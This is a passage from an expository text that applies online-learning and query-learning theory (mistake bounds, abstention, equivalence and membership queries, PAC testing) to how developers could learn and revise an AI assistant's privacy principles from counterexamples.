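A learner with a mistake bound of four could still make a million correct predictions and then four wrong ones. As Littlestone points out, the bound doesn't limit how late the mistakes can come, because the adversary, like the teacher in Gold's model, can hold back the decisive cases. The proportion of wrong predictions must still approach zero as the number of predictions grows.

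The bound also counts every mistake equally, whether the assistant withholds a birthday or reveals an address to a stalker. For moral concepts, the two limitations can make each other worse. A decision with very high stakes may be unlike any case the learner has seen, so its past verdicts may not determine what it should do. Mistakes are most likely on such decisions, and the learner could make all the mistakes the bound allows on a few of them.

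As a precaution, the learner can look for cases on which the remaining rules disagree and ask about them before anything depends on the answer. This works well when each question splits the rules roughly in half. With ten well-chosen questions, the learner would identify the correct cut-off among the 1,024 without making a mistake in use.

But some classes have no such questions. One example contains a rule $h$ and, for each case $x'$, a rule that disagrees with $h$ only on $x'$. If $h$ is the target, each verdict eliminates at most one of the other rules, so the developer has to ask about every case to be sure. Yet the Littlestone dimension of this class is only 1, because a learner that follows $h$ until its first mistake then knows the exception. Even with a mistake bound of 1, the learner may get the most important decision wrong, because that decision may be the exception.

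Such classes are hard to exclude. Any language rich enough to state principles can also state exceptions, so the developer's hypotheses may include "share only with consent and no foreseeable harm, except with this particular caller tomorrow". People would normally dismiss the exception because the rule is simpler without it. That preference is sensible, but it adds an assumption about the target that the mistake bound doesn't justify.

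### Letting the learner say "I don't know"

A learner could also avoid mistakes by declining to predict. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes a framework called KWIK, in which the learner may answer "I don't know" and then see the true verdict. Any prediction it does make must be correct, and the aim is to limit how often it abstains.

For a finite class, the general method is to predict only when every rule in the version space agrees. When the learner abstains, at least two rules disagree, so the verdict eliminates at least one. The learner therefore abstains at most $|\mathcal{H}| - 1$ times, which is 15 times for the sixteen lists, compared with at most 4 mistakes for halving.

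The learner can need that many abstentions. Suppose the target is the full list {C, N, H, L}, and the cases arrive in order of how many conditions hold, starting with none. When a case arrives in which only C and N hold, the earlier verdicts have eliminated the empty list, {C} and {N}. Of the remaining lists, only {C, N} permits sharing, so the learner has to abstain, and the verdict eliminates just that list. This happens for all 15 lists other than the target. With 30 conditions, a learner that avoids every mistake could have to abstain over a billion times, while one that strikes out conditions makes at most 30 mistakes.

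Allowing a few mistakes sharply reduces the number of abstentions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, consider a learner that may make one mistake. With 1,024 cut-offs, it could follow the majority whenever fewer than 32 rules disagree with it, and abstain otherwise. Each abstention then eliminates at least 32 rules, so there can be at most 32 abstentions before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, which the learner can eliminate one abstention at a time. The total is at most about 64 abstentions instead of 1,023, and adjusting the threshold along the way reduces this to about 45.

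Their method for lists of conditions is even more useful for the privacy example. The learner tracks which conditions it has confirmed, which it has removed and which are still undecided.

- If a confirmed condition fails, it predicts "forbidden".
- If only struck-out conditions fail, or none do, it predicts "permitted".
- If no confirmed condition fails but two or more open ones do, it predicts "forbidden". If this is wrong, it strikes out all of them.
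- If no confirmed condition fails and exactly one open one does, it abstains, and the verdict settles whether that condition belongs on the list.

Each mistake resolves at least two conditions and each abstention resolves one. With four conditions, the learner makes at most four mistakes and abstentions combined, of which at most two are mistakes. On the address, birthday and film cases, it makes one mistake and abstains once. Like the method of striking out conditions, it never permits sharing that the target forbids. KWIK may need 15 abstentions because it also never refuses unnecessarily, the less serious error in this example.

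Abstaining helps only if someone else can make the decision in time. If a paramedic asks about an unconscious man's allergies, an assistant that waits for advice has in effect refused. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies learners that can consult a mentor when some mistakes are irreparable. Each round carries some chance of catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise its chance of getting through every round without one. The paper proves that, in general, a learner either consults the mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

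However, if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is learnable in the standard online model, an algorithm by Plaut and colleagues makes both the shortfall and the rate of asking approach zero over time. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for environments where the learner's actions can have permanent effects. A finite mistake bound is therefore useful even when mistakes are unacceptable, since it can show that the need for supervision will decline, provided the mentor is available and right when the learner asks.

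### Learning a person's values from surprises

Researchers have also proved mistake bounds for learning what a person values, rather than the verdicts of a single rule. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function, a numerical measure of what the person is trying to achieve. Observing one task is never enough to determine the reward function, because infinitely many reward functions would produce the same behaviour.

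*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that acts for the same person in many tasks. The person's values stay fixed across tasks, and each task adds its own known reward. In the paper's driving example, the task might reward successful parking, while the person's values include courtesy, so the agent shouldn't box in the neighbouring cars. The agent proposes how to act. If its proposal is worse than the best option by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$, measured by the person's values and the task's reward together, the person is surprised and demonstrates what to do. Each surprise counts as a mistake.

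Suppose the person's values consist of weights on $d$ features, each between $-1$ and $1$. The agent keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in $d$ dimensions, that contains every set of weights still possible. It acts as though the weights at the centre were correct. When the person demonstrates a better option, the true weights must favour that option over the agent's by more than the weights at the centre do. This excludes half of the ellipsoid, and the agent draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. Its volume is at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the old one. The volume can't shrink forever, because weights very close to the true ones never lead to a mistake larger than $\epsilon$ and so always remain. Comparing the first volume with the smallest possible one gives at most

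$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

surprises. For four features and a tolerance of 0.1, this is 175. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force a number of surprises that grows in proportion to $d \ln(1/\epsilon)$, so some growth with the number of features is unavoidable.

The tolerance addresses the same problem as rounding the cut-off for harm. Weights are continuous, so without a tolerance an adversary could keep asking about finer and finer differences.

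However, the agent may never learn the person's values. If it faces the same task every day, it can keep copying the first demonstration without learning how the person would want it to act in other tasks. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can identify the weights to within $\epsilon$ by a binary search on each one. Amin and colleagues say that a poor choice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't notice it. That is reasonable for matters of taste but less so for moral principles, since a disclosure can harm someone whether or not the person supervising the assistant notices.

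More recent work limits the total loss from mistakes instead of their number. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a junior doctor who recommends a treatment for each patient and then sees which one a senior doctor chooses. The senior doctor weighs $d$ attributes of each treatment according to a fixed but hidden criterion. The junior doctor's loss on each patient is the difference in value between the two treatments by that criterion. An earlier algorithm, in *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025), had a bound that grew with the logarithm of the number of rounds (here, patients). Gupta and colleagues prove that their algorithm keeps the total loss below $13\sqrt{d}$ for any number of patients, and that no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

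A bound on total loss suits moral principles better than a bound on the number of errors, because it gives serious errors more weight than harmless slips. Gupta and colleagues' bound implies that the learner can lose more than $\epsilon$ on fewer than $13\sqrt{d}/\epsilon$ occasions. But they scale the criterion and the treatments so that no single choice can lose more than 2, and their theorem can't rule out a loss of that size on any particular patient. How bad that would be depends on what the scale measures.

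## Equivalence queries: proposing a whole rule and receiving a counterexample

In the mistake-bound model, the learner answers one case at a time without having to reveal the rule behind its answers. A developer who revises a principle instead proposes a whole text that decides every case at once, then waits for someone to find a case it gets wrong. Angluin (1988) formalized this kind of exchange in *Queries and Concept Learning*. The learner keeps asking equivalence queries, normally proposing only rules from the hypothesis class, until the oracle answers yes.

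The oracle may return any valid counterexample, so a method succeeds only if it works for every possible choice of counterexamples. The learner must also eventually stop with exactly the right rule, which it can recognize because the oracle answers yes when a proposed rule is correct. Gold's learner is not required to stop, because it receives no such signal.

Of the three models, this one most closely matches how a principle is revised, because the feedback depends on the current draft. A tester who reads "the assistant may share personal information if the person consented" looks for a case that this wording gets wrong, and would look for different cases if the wording were different.

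### From mistakes to counterexamples and back

A learner with a mistake bound of $M$ can also learn from equivalence queries, using a conversion that Angluin credits to Littlestone. The learner proposes the rule formed by its current predictions on all possible cases. Any counterexample is a case it would have predicted wrongly, so it updates as it would after a mistake and proposes the resulting rule. It receives at most $M$ counterexamples, and so needs at most $M + 1$ proposals.

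In the reverse conversion, a learner that needs at most $q$ equivalence queries uses its current proposal to predict the verdict on each case that arrives. The first case it gets wrong is a counterexample to that proposal, which the learner uses to form its next one. It makes at most $q - 1$ mistakes. If the learner may propose any rule, the best achievable number of proposals is therefore the Littlestone dimension plus one, as Chase and Freitag show.

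The first conversion can take the learner outside the hypothesis class, because the learner's predictions don't always form a rule in the class. With the sixteen lists of conditions, they do form one if the learner strikes out conditions as before. After each correction, the lists still possible are all those that can be made from the surviving conditions. If one of these conditions fails in some case, at least half of the possible lists forbid sharing. If none fails, they all permit it. The list of all surviving conditions therefore gives the majority verdict on every case, with ties going to "forbidden", and this list is in the class. Angluin proves the same for a wider family of rules. The developer needs at most five proposals, counting the correct one.

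### One permitted case among many

Other classes are much less convenient. Suppose a company has 1,024 employees, and its AI assistant may disclose salaries to exactly one of them, the payroll officer. The developer doesn't know who that is. There are 1,024 cases, one for each employee who might ask, and each rule in the class permits disclosure in exactly one.

The developer proposes that Anna may see the salaries, and an adversarial oracle replies that she may not. This counterexample is valid, but it eliminates only one name. The oracle can reply this way to every proposal until one name is left, which takes 1,023 wrong proposals, or $n - 1$ for $n$ cases. Angluin shows that membership queries don't help, since asking about Boris also eliminates only Boris.

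Yet the Littlestone dimension of this class is 1, because a learner that predicts "forbidden" for everyone makes only one mistake, as in the example with one forbidden topic. This learner's first proposal would be "nobody may see the salaries". The only possible counterexample is the payroll officer, so the second proposal is correct. But a proper learner isn't allowed to make that first proposal, because the developer knows that somebody may see the salaries, and so the rule isn't in the class.

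Proper learners do much better if the counterexample is chosen at random. When the developer wrongly proposes Anna, the proposal and the target disagree on exactly two cases, Anna and the payroll officer. If the oracle picks either with equal probability, each wrong proposal has an even chance of revealing the answer. The developer therefore makes at most two wrong proposals on average, regardless of the number of employees.

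### Keeping the proposals readable

Braverman and colleagues give several reasons for requiring proper proposals. Developers usually update a model's parameters within a fixed architecture, and rules from a fixed class take little computation to evaluate and are often interpretable. For written principles, interpretability matters most. A developer may insist that every draft be short and readable, partly because people have to judge a draft before they can object to it.

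"Nobody may see the salaries" is as short and readable as any rule in the class. The developer would reject it only because it is certain to be wrong. But it is an excellent draft, because it is wrong about only one person and her complaint completes the search. A developer who tests only drafts that could be the final text can't use it. If the draft is tested on real users, though, the payroll officer can't do her job until she complains.

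In other classes, the useful draft is more complicated than the rule it helps to find. Suppose a principle may state at most two grounds for sharing information, each a list of conditions. The target rule permits sharing if the person consented and no harm is foreseeable, or if a life is in danger and the recipient needs the information. The second ground lets the assistant tell the paramedic about the unconscious man's allergies.

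The same rule can be written as four requirements, each with two alternatives: consent or danger, consent or need, danger or no harm, and need or no harm. Sharing is permitted when all four are met. A learner can find them by starting with all ten requirements that mention one or two of the four conditions and striking out any that fails in a permitted counterexample. It needs at most six corrections. But suppose the first counterexample lacks only danger, the second only harmlessness, and the third only consent. The next proposal then permits sharing when the recipient needs the information and at least two of the other three conditions hold. Writing that proposal as grounds for sharing takes three lists of conditions, so a developer who insists on two could not propose it.

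Insisting on two grounds can make the search impractical. Angluin reports that if conditions may also appear in negated form, no method using only equivalence queries can run in polynomial time while keeping to a fixed limit of two or more grounds, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The learner that may propose lists of alternatives does run in polynomial time.

*Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* (Angluin, 1990) explains the difficulty through "approximate fingerprints". A class has them if, for every short proposal, there is some case on which very few of the possible targets agree with the proposal. An adversary can return that case as the counterexample and rule out only those few targets. For the proposal that names Anna, the fingerprint is Anna's request. In Angluin's harder examples, every possible target has a short description but their majority vote doesn't,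 so the draft that would help most is too long to propose. An entry in the Encyclopedia of Algorithms (2014) describes a compromise for rules that state alternative grounds. The learner's proposals have an extra layer of nesting and can be longer than the target by a factor of about $n^2/\log^2 n$ for $n$ conditions. Even then, the method needs a hypothetical device that solves hard search problems at once.

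The number of extra drafts a developer must allow depends on the class. Chase and Freitag measure this with the consistency dimension, the smallest number $m$ such that the learner is allowed to propose every rule that, on any $m$ cases, agrees with some rule in the class. "Nobody may see the salaries" agrees with some rule in the class on any 1,023 employees, but with none on all 1,024. Allowing the learner to propose it lowers the consistency dimension from 1,024 to 2. Chase and Freitag prove that when the consistency dimension $m$ is at least 2 and the Littlestone dimension is $d$, the learner needs at most $m^d$ proposals. With the extra draft, this gives $2^1 = 2$, the number found above. They also prove that some fixed number of proposals is enough against an adversary exactly when both dimensions are finite.

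### Asking about particular cases

Membership queries can solve the two-ground problem without long drafts if every condition counts in favour of sharing. The method is to change a single feature of a case and see whether the verdict changes.

The learner first proposes that nothing may be shared. Suppose the counterexample is the courier who needs a customer's address, when the customer has agreed to share it and no harm is foreseeable. The learner asks whether the courier could have the address without the customer's consent. The verdict is "forbidden", so the learner keeps consent as a condition. Sharing would still be permitted if the courier didn't need the address, so the learner drops need. Sharing would be forbidden if harm were foreseeable, so the learner keeps the condition that no harm is foreseeable. The learner has now found the first ground for sharing, which is consent and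 no foreseeable harm.

The learner proposes this ground alone and receives the paramedic as a counterexample. Three more questions of the same kind give the second ground, and the third proposal is correct. Angluin proves that for $m$ grounds and $n$ conditions, this method needs at most $m + 1$ equivalence queries and $mn$ membership queries, which is three and eight in this example. She also proves that if the oracle answered proposals only with yes or no, without counterexamples, some classes of this kind would need exponentially many queries.

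The method assumes that people can judge the altered cases. Angluin gives the example of X-rays, where a system may struggle to construct a realistic image with exactly the features a query needs. Moral cases have a similar problem, because the learner can't always change one condition and leave the rest alone. For example, removing a person's consent may itself make harm foreseeable.

Membership queries can also locate the faulty part of a long text. Angluin describes a system by Shapiro for correcting programs written as logical axioms. When a program derived something false, the system asked the user about the intermediate steps until it found a wrong axiom. A developer whose principle permits a bad disclosure could likewise ask whether the person really consented and whether the harm was unforeseeable before deciding which provision to rewrite.

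Angluin's best-known algorithm, L*, uses both kinds of query to learn finite automata. A finite automaton has finitely many states, moves between them as it reads a sequence of events, and gives a verdict that depends only on its current state. Such rules are useful when the history of a case matters. For example, if withdrawing consent is final, an assistant must ignore any later click on "agree".

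L* keeps a table. Each row is a history, each column is a possible continuation, and each entry is the verdict after that history and continuation. As *Grammatical Inference* (2010) outlines the method, the learner uses membership queries to complete the table, proposes the automaton it describes, uses any counterexample to extend the table, and repeats. The table has to pass two tests before the learner proposes anything. *Learning Automata* (2024) gives them in full:

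- The table is *closed* if adding one event to any history in the table leads to a row that is already there.
- It is *consistent* if histories with identical rows still have identical rows after the same further event.

At first the learner asks only whether sharing is permitted now. Someone who has never consented and someone who has withdrawn consent both get "forbidden", so the learner treats them as in the same state. Its first proposal therefore permits sharing if a person consents, withdraws and consents again. The oracle returns that history as a counterexample. Adding it makes the learner's table inconsistent, because consenting changes the verdict for the person who had never consented but not for the one who had withdrawn. The learner then adds a column for the verdict after the person next consents.

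| History | Sharing now | Sharing after a further consent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Consented | Permitted | Permitted |
| Consented, then withdrew | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The three different rows are the three states of the target, and the second proposal is correct. Angluin shows that, in general, the running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

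Neither kind of query is enough alone. An automaton can permit just one sequence out of exponentially many, so a learner limited to membership queries might have to guess sequences until it finds the right one. Angluin uses fingerprints to prove that no polynomial-time method can succeed with equivalence queries alone. For moral principles, this suggests that a developer should follow up each counterexample with questions about similar cases before redrafting.

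### Counterexamples that don't work against the learner

The result for the payroll officer depends on an oracle that always gives the least useful answer, which few real testers would do. Braverman and colleagues consider counterexamples that come from users flagging a deployed model's responses. They ask how fast a proper learner can finish when the choice of counterexamples doesn't systematically work against it. In their version, the environment may also accept a rule that is good enough but not exactly right.

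Their condition is symmetry. A counterexample generator is symmetric if it would return the same case when the proposal and the target changed places. If the choice is random, the probabilities must be the same. Formally, for any two rules $h$ and $c$ and any earlier proposals,

$$\mathrm{CE}(h, c \mid h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}) = \mathrm{CE}(c, h \mid h_1, \dots, h_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathrm{CE}(h, c \mid \dots)$ is the case returned when the learner proposes $h$ and the target is $c$. The payroll adversary breaks this condition. It returns Anna if the developer proposes Anna and the target is Boris, but Boris if the two change places.

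Choosing counterexamples at random is symmetric. Any method that returns the first case, in a fixed order, on which the two rules disagree is also symmetric. For example, a tester might always report the simplest failure.

Braverman and colleagues prove that a proper learner needs at most $2d + 1$ proposals on average to learn a finite class of Littlestone dimension $d$ against any symmetric generator. A counterexample makes progress if the rules that survive it have a smaller Littlestone dimension than the current version space.

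1. Take two different rules $h$ and $c$ in $V$ and a case $x$ on which they disagree. As in the mistake-bound argument, the rules that side with $h$ on $x$ and the rules that side with $c$ can't both have dimension $d$.
2. So $x$ makes progress either when $h$ is the proposal and $c$ the target, or when they change places. A symmetric generator is equally likely to return $x$ in both situations. If $F(h, c)$ is the probability of no progress when $h$ is the proposal and $c$ the target, then $F(h, c) + F(c, h) \le 1$.
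3. Now imagine a game in which an opponent draws the target from some probability distribution $q$. If the learner draws its proposal from $q$ as well, the inequality gives $2F(q, q) \le 1$, so the learner fails to make progress at most half the time.
4. The learner doesn't know $q$. But by von Neumann's minimax theorem, if a finite game of this kind has a good reply to every $q$, it also has one distribution over proposals that is equally good against every target. The learner draws from that.

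Let $E(k)$ be the greatest expected number of proposals still needed at dimension $k$, including the correct one. At dimension 0 only one rule is left, so $E(0) = 1$. Each proposal has at least an even chance of lowering the dimension, so

$$E(k) \le 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}E(k) + \tfrac{1}{2}E(k-1).$$

This simplifies to $E(k) \le E(k-1) + 2$, so $E(d) \le 2d + 1$. For the payroll officer, the average number of proposals is at most three.

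No learner can do much better against every symmetric generator. Braverman and colleagues take the deepest mistake tree that the class shatters and have the generator return the case where the proposal's path and the target's path separate. If the target's path is random, a proposal follows it past the first case half the time, past the second a quarter of the time, and so on. Each counterexample therefore moves the learner down at most two levels on average, so some classes and targets need at least about $d/2$ proposals.

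The minimax learner is hard to imitate in practice. It chooses its drafts at random, and it requires knowledge of how the generator picks counterexamples. A company rarely knows which failures its users will notice and report. Braverman and colleagues list the need for this knowledge among the assumptions they would like to relax.

If counterexamples come at random from a known distribution, the learner doesn't need the lottery. In the payroll example, a learner using Braverman and colleagues' method proposes whichever remaining employee asks about salaries least often. The true payroll officer asks at least as often, so she has at least an even chance of being the counterexample. In *Simple and Fast Algorithms for Interactive Machine Learning with Random Counter-examples* (Bhatia, 2018), the learner proposes the rule in the class that agrees most often with the majority vote, which leads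 to the same choice in this example. In general, Bhatia's method needs at most $\log_{4/3}|\mathcal{H}|$ counterexamples on average, about 24 for 1,024 rules.

The same example shows why the theorem needs a finite class. If the employees are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and employee $n$ asks with probability $2^{-n}$, then no employee asks least often. If the developer proposes employee 10 and the target is employee 20, the counterexample is employee 10 with probability 1,024/1,025. Whatever the developer proposes, the target may be so much further down the list that the developer learns almost nothing from the counterexample. The Littlestone dimension is still 1, but no fixed number of proposals is enough on average. The developer can still go through the employees in order and eventually reach the right one, as in Gold's model.

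### When users say only that an answer is wrong

When only two verdicts are possible, a complaint about one also gives the correction, but when there are more, it may not. For example, an assistant asked for someone's address might share it, refuse, ask the owner first, or give only the city. A user who flags the response as bad rules out one of these four options without showing which of the other three is right.

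Braverman and colleagues call this bandit feedback. They prove that, with $k$ possible answers, a proper learner needs on the order of $d \cdot k \log k$ proposals on average against a symmetric generator, compared with on the order of $d$ when the counterexample includes the right answer. The factor $k \log k$ is 32 times as large for sixteen answers as for two.

The learner isn't told the right answers to the cases flagged so far, so it keeps an "expert" for each possible sequence of them. Each expert predicts as if its sequence were correct. After each new complaint, experts that would have given the rejected answer lose weight and the others gain. Among those that gain, experts with little weight gain proportionally more, because the one with the true sequence may have started with almost none. Each complaint tends either to raise that expert's weight or to lower the Littlestone dimension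 of its version space. The dimension can fall at most $d$ times, and the weight can't rise for long without such a fall.

Some classes of rules require the extra complaints. Braverman and colleagues give an example with about $k^d$ rules, in which a random complaint reduces the logarithm of the number of remaining rules by only about $1/k$. The logarithm starts near $d \log k$, so the learner needs on the order of $d \cdot k \log k$ complaints. Whether other classes are easier is an open question. Either way, when there are many possible responses, asking users what the assistant should have done is likely to save many rounds of revision.

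### Who chooses the counterexample

The most useful oracle would choose counterexamples to teach the learner. In *Teaching via Best-Case Counterexamples in the Learning-with-Equivalence-Queries Paradigm*, Kumar, Chen and Singla (2021) study a teacher who knows both the target and how the learner picks its next proposal. They show that, for lists drawn from $n$ conditions, such a teacher needs one counterexample. If an adversary chooses the counterexamples, the learner can need a number proportional to $n$, and the same can be true on average if they are chosen at random. If the oracle answers only yes or no, the number of proposals grows like $2^n$.

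For the sixteen lists, the teacher can answer a learner that starts with the full list by returning the target's tell-tale, such as the birthday case for {C, H}.

The table gives the greatest number of wrong proposals for a proper learner that chooses its proposals well.

| Who chooses the counterexample | Payroll officer among 1,024 employees | Sixteen lists of conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the oracle answers only yes or no | 1,023 | 15 |
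| An adversary | 1,023 | 4 |
| Chance, with all cases equally likely | 2 on average | At most 4 |
| A tester who returns the first failure in a known order | 1 | 1 |
| A helpful teacher | 1 | 1 |

A tester who checks cases in a fixed order can match the helpful teacher without knowing the target. If the tester checks employees alphabetically and the developer proposes the last name on the list, the first disagreement must be the payroll officer. For the lists, the tester can check the simplest cases first, meaning those in which the fewest conditions hold. The first case that the full list wrongly forbids is then the one where exactly the target's conditions hold, which a helpful teacher would also choose. If the tester instead started with cases in which most conditions hold, each counterexample might remove only one condition.

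A generator of hard cases, whether a person or a language model, can't be a helpful teacher in this sense, because it doesn't know the target. It isn't trying to slow the developer down, but it can have the same effect as an adversary if it looks for only one kind of failure. Many safety testers search for harmful conduct that a principle permits. In the payroll example, a draft naming Anna has only one such failure, which is Anna herself, so these testers would give exactly the adversary's answers.

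Angluin defines a separate query for each kind of failure. A subset query tests whether the target permits everything the proposal permits and, if not, returns a case the proposal wrongly permits. A superset query tests for the opposite failure and returns a case the proposal wrongly forbids. In the class where exactly one case is permitted, she shows that subset queries can still take $n - 1$ attempts, while the counterexample to a single superset query reveals the target. If exactly one case were forbidden, subset queries would have the advantage instead. A developer who doesn't know which situation applies needs testers who look for both wrong permissions and wrong refusals.

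User complaints are often one-sided in the other direction. The payroll officer will complain if the assistant refuses her, but an employee who wrongly receives the salaries may keep quiet. Complaints are therefore most useful for correcting drafts that start out too strict, which are also safer to deploy.

A generator is most likely to be symmetric if it doesn't tailor its cases to the draft. A tester could write and order a varied list of cases before seeing the draft, then report the first one the draft gets wrong. This meets Braverman and colleagues' condition by construction. But a list written in advance may miss a case that a careful reader of the draft would have thought of, so the draft may pass every case and still be wrong.

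## What it shows when no counterexample is found

When an equivalence oracle answers yes, the rule is right, but a developer has testers instead of an oracle. If the testers search for a week and find nothing wrong with the draft, the developer may treat this as a yes. They could also find nothing wrong with a faulty draft if they looked in the wrong places. Premise 4 of the convergence argument excludes this case by assuming that a counterexample turns up whenever the current rule is wrong.

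### Acceptance without correctness

Braverman and colleagues let the environment accept a rule that is only good enough. Their bound of $2d + 1$ proposals therefore limits how long the exchange lasts but does not imply that the final rule is right, since even an environment that accepted every first proposal would satisfy the definition.

In their model, a generator that works through a fixed sequence of cases accepts any proposal that gives the right verdict on all of them. The hypothesis class determines what acceptance proves. Suppose the sequence consists of the address, birthday and film cases. Of the 16 lists of conditions, only {C, H} gives the right verdict on all three, so a list that passes must be the target. But if rules can take any form, the three cases fix the verdict for only three of the 16 kinds of case, so $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ rules pass. Some of those rules let the assistant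 tell the paramedic about the unconscious man's allergies, and others, including {C, H}, don't. A finite test can prove that a rule is right only by relying on premise 2, that the target is in the class.

### Testing on random cases

Angluin doubted that human experts could answer equivalence queries correctly and suggested random testing as a practical substitute. The developer draws cases at random from some population, such as the requests that users send, and people judge each one. Any case the draft gets wrong is a counterexample, and if there are none, the developer proceeds as though the oracle had answered yes.

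A draft's error rate is the share of the population on which it differs from the target. Let $\epsilon$ be the highest error rate the developer will tolerate, and let $\delta$ be the tolerated chance of ever accepting a draft with an error rate above $\epsilon$. The number of cases needed follows in three steps.

1. A draft with an error rate above $\epsilon$ passes each random case with probability less than $1 - \epsilon$. It passes $q$ independent cases with probability at most $(1 - \epsilon)^q \le e^{-\epsilon q}$.
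2. Every new draft is another opportunity for a bad one to pass by luck. The developer therefore allows the $i$-th test a failure chance of only $\delta/2^i$. However many drafts there are, these chances add up to less than $\delta$.
3. Setting $e^{-\epsilon q_i} = \delta/2^i$ and solving for the number of cases in the $i$-th test gives

$$q_i = \frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + i \ln 2\right).$$

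*On the Usability of Probably Approximately Correct Implication Bases* (2017) divides the failure chance in the same way. Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025), in *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, give the formula in this form, rounded up to a whole number. They want to learn which inputs a program accepts. Running the program on an input shows whether it accepts that input, but no run will confirm that a general description of the program's behaviour is correct.

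With $\delta$ at 5%, the formula gives these numbers:

| Tolerated error rate | Cases for the first draft | Cases for the tenth draft |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 369 | 993 |
| 0.1% | 3,689 | 9,928 |
| One in a million | About 3.7 million | About 9.9 million |

At a tolerated error rate of 1%, each further draft adds about 69 cases, and so does halving $\delta$. Lowering that rate adds far more, since a rate one tenth as high requires ten times as many cases. At one verdict a minute, 3.7 million verdicts would take one person about 30 years of full-time work.

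Later drafts face longer tests because each new draft is another chance for a flawed one to pass. If the developer tests every draft on 300 cases, a draft that is wrong on 1% of the population has about a 5% chance of passing. If the developer tries twenty such drafts, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

The calculation also assumes fresh cases for each draft. A developer who edits a draft until it passes an old test knows only that it fits the cases in that test. If the hypothesis class is small, one set of cases can serve for every draft. For the sixteen lists, allowing each a failure chance of $\delta/16$ makes 577 cases enough, however often the developer reuses them. Principles in ordinary language rarely come from a class that small.

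### Probably approximately correct

A learner that replaces the oracle with these tests meets a standard that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the probability distribution of cases in the population, the final rule $h$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\left[\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(h(x) \neq c(x)\big) \le \epsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

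The outer probability is over the random choice of test cases, and the inner one is the error rate. The developer needs to be able to draw cases from $\mathcal{D}$ but doesn't need to know $\mathcal{D}$ itself. The 5% is the chance that the procedure accepts a bad draft at some point. The chance that a given accepted draft is bad is different, because it also depends on how good the drafts were to begin with. For example, if a developer writes only bad drafts, every draft that passes will be bad.

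Angluin shows that this standard can be much easier to meet than exact learning. In the payroll example, an adversary can force a proper learner to make 1,023 wrong proposals. Suppose the developer instead sees about 1,700 random requests for salaries, each with its verdict. If the payroll officer made one of them, the developer names her in the rule. Otherwise, the developer names any employee who hasn't made a request. With probability 95%, everyone who makes more than 0.5% of requests will have appeared in the sample. If the developer then names the wrong person, that person and the officer together make at most 1% of requests. The rule is therefore approximately correct, even though it refuses the only person entitled to see the salaries and shows them to someone else.

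A rule with a very low error rate can still fail on the cases that matter most. If an assistant handles ten million requests a day, a 1% error rate allows 100,000 wrong responses, and all of them could concern people in danger. A developer who knows where the danger lies can test those requests separately. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for the whereabouts of someone who has reported harassment. Testing the first draft on 369 random requests of this kind without finding an error limits the error rate among them to 1%, or one in a million of all requests. Reaching the same limit by sampling from all requests would take about 3.7 million cases. The separate test doesn't cover serious errors of a kind the developer didn't anticipate.

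### Why hard cases don't count as random ones

A generator of hard cases, such as a language model that looks for situations where the draft fails, samples from its own population. If the draft passes 369 of the generator's cases, the formula can at most give an upper bound on the error rate for further cases from the same generator. Even that bound requires the cases to be independent, which they may not be, since a generator that finds a promising theme may produce 369 variations on it.

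The failure rate on generated cases can overstate or understate the failure rate on real requests. A draft that fails one generated case in five may fail on only one real request in a million, while another may pass every generated case and still fail every week on some ordinary request that the generator never produced.

Users can also change the mix of requests after the test. Once people know that consent is enough, a harasser may trick a woman into signing a form, and requests that were rare in the sample become common. The PAC guarantee covers only the distribution that the developer tested.

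### What a failed search is worth

Targeted search is nevertheless much better than random testing at finding rare errors. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* studies a learner that can ask a person for verdicts on particular cases and can also ask them to search a database for a counterexample to its current rule. In some problems, the search reduces the work exponentially. For example, if all 1,024 employees are equally likely to ask about salaries, an average of 1,024 random requests are needed to reach one from the payroll officer, while someone who looks up "payroll" in the staff directory finds her at once.

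The more likely a search was to find a counterexample if the draft was wrong, the more its failure should reassure the developer. Suppose the developer initially gives the draft a 50% chance of being right, a 30% chance of having an error within the testers' reach, and a 20% chance of having an error only beyond it. The testers would find an error within reach nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, the chance of an error within reach falls from 30% to about 4%. The chance that the draft is right rises to about 68%, but the chance of an error beyond the testers' reach also rises, to about 27%. Most of the remaining doubt therefore concerns cases the testers couldn't have found. For example, they might have written only single requests, when the draft fails only after a long conversation.

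*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) studies learners whose final rule must give the right verdict on any case even after an adversary changes up to $\rho$ of its features. During learning, an oracle searches for counterexamples among all the cases that differ from a sampled case in at most $\lambda$ features. If $\lambda = \rho$, there are learners that succeed whatever distribution the cases come from. If $\lambda < \rho$, no learner can do this for a wide variety of classes of rules, even though the oracle never misses a counterexample within the smaller radius.

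Random cases alone are a poor defence against this adversary. For lists of conditions, Gourdeau shows that the number of random cases needed grows at least as fast as $2^\rho$, even if all combinations of conditions are equally common. Suppose, for example, that the target requires 20 conditions and each holds in half of all cases, independently of the others. The target then permits sharing in about one case in a million, so the draft "never share" would pass almost any random test. But a typical case lacks only ten of the conditions, and if someone brings those ten about, the draft wrongly forbids sharing.

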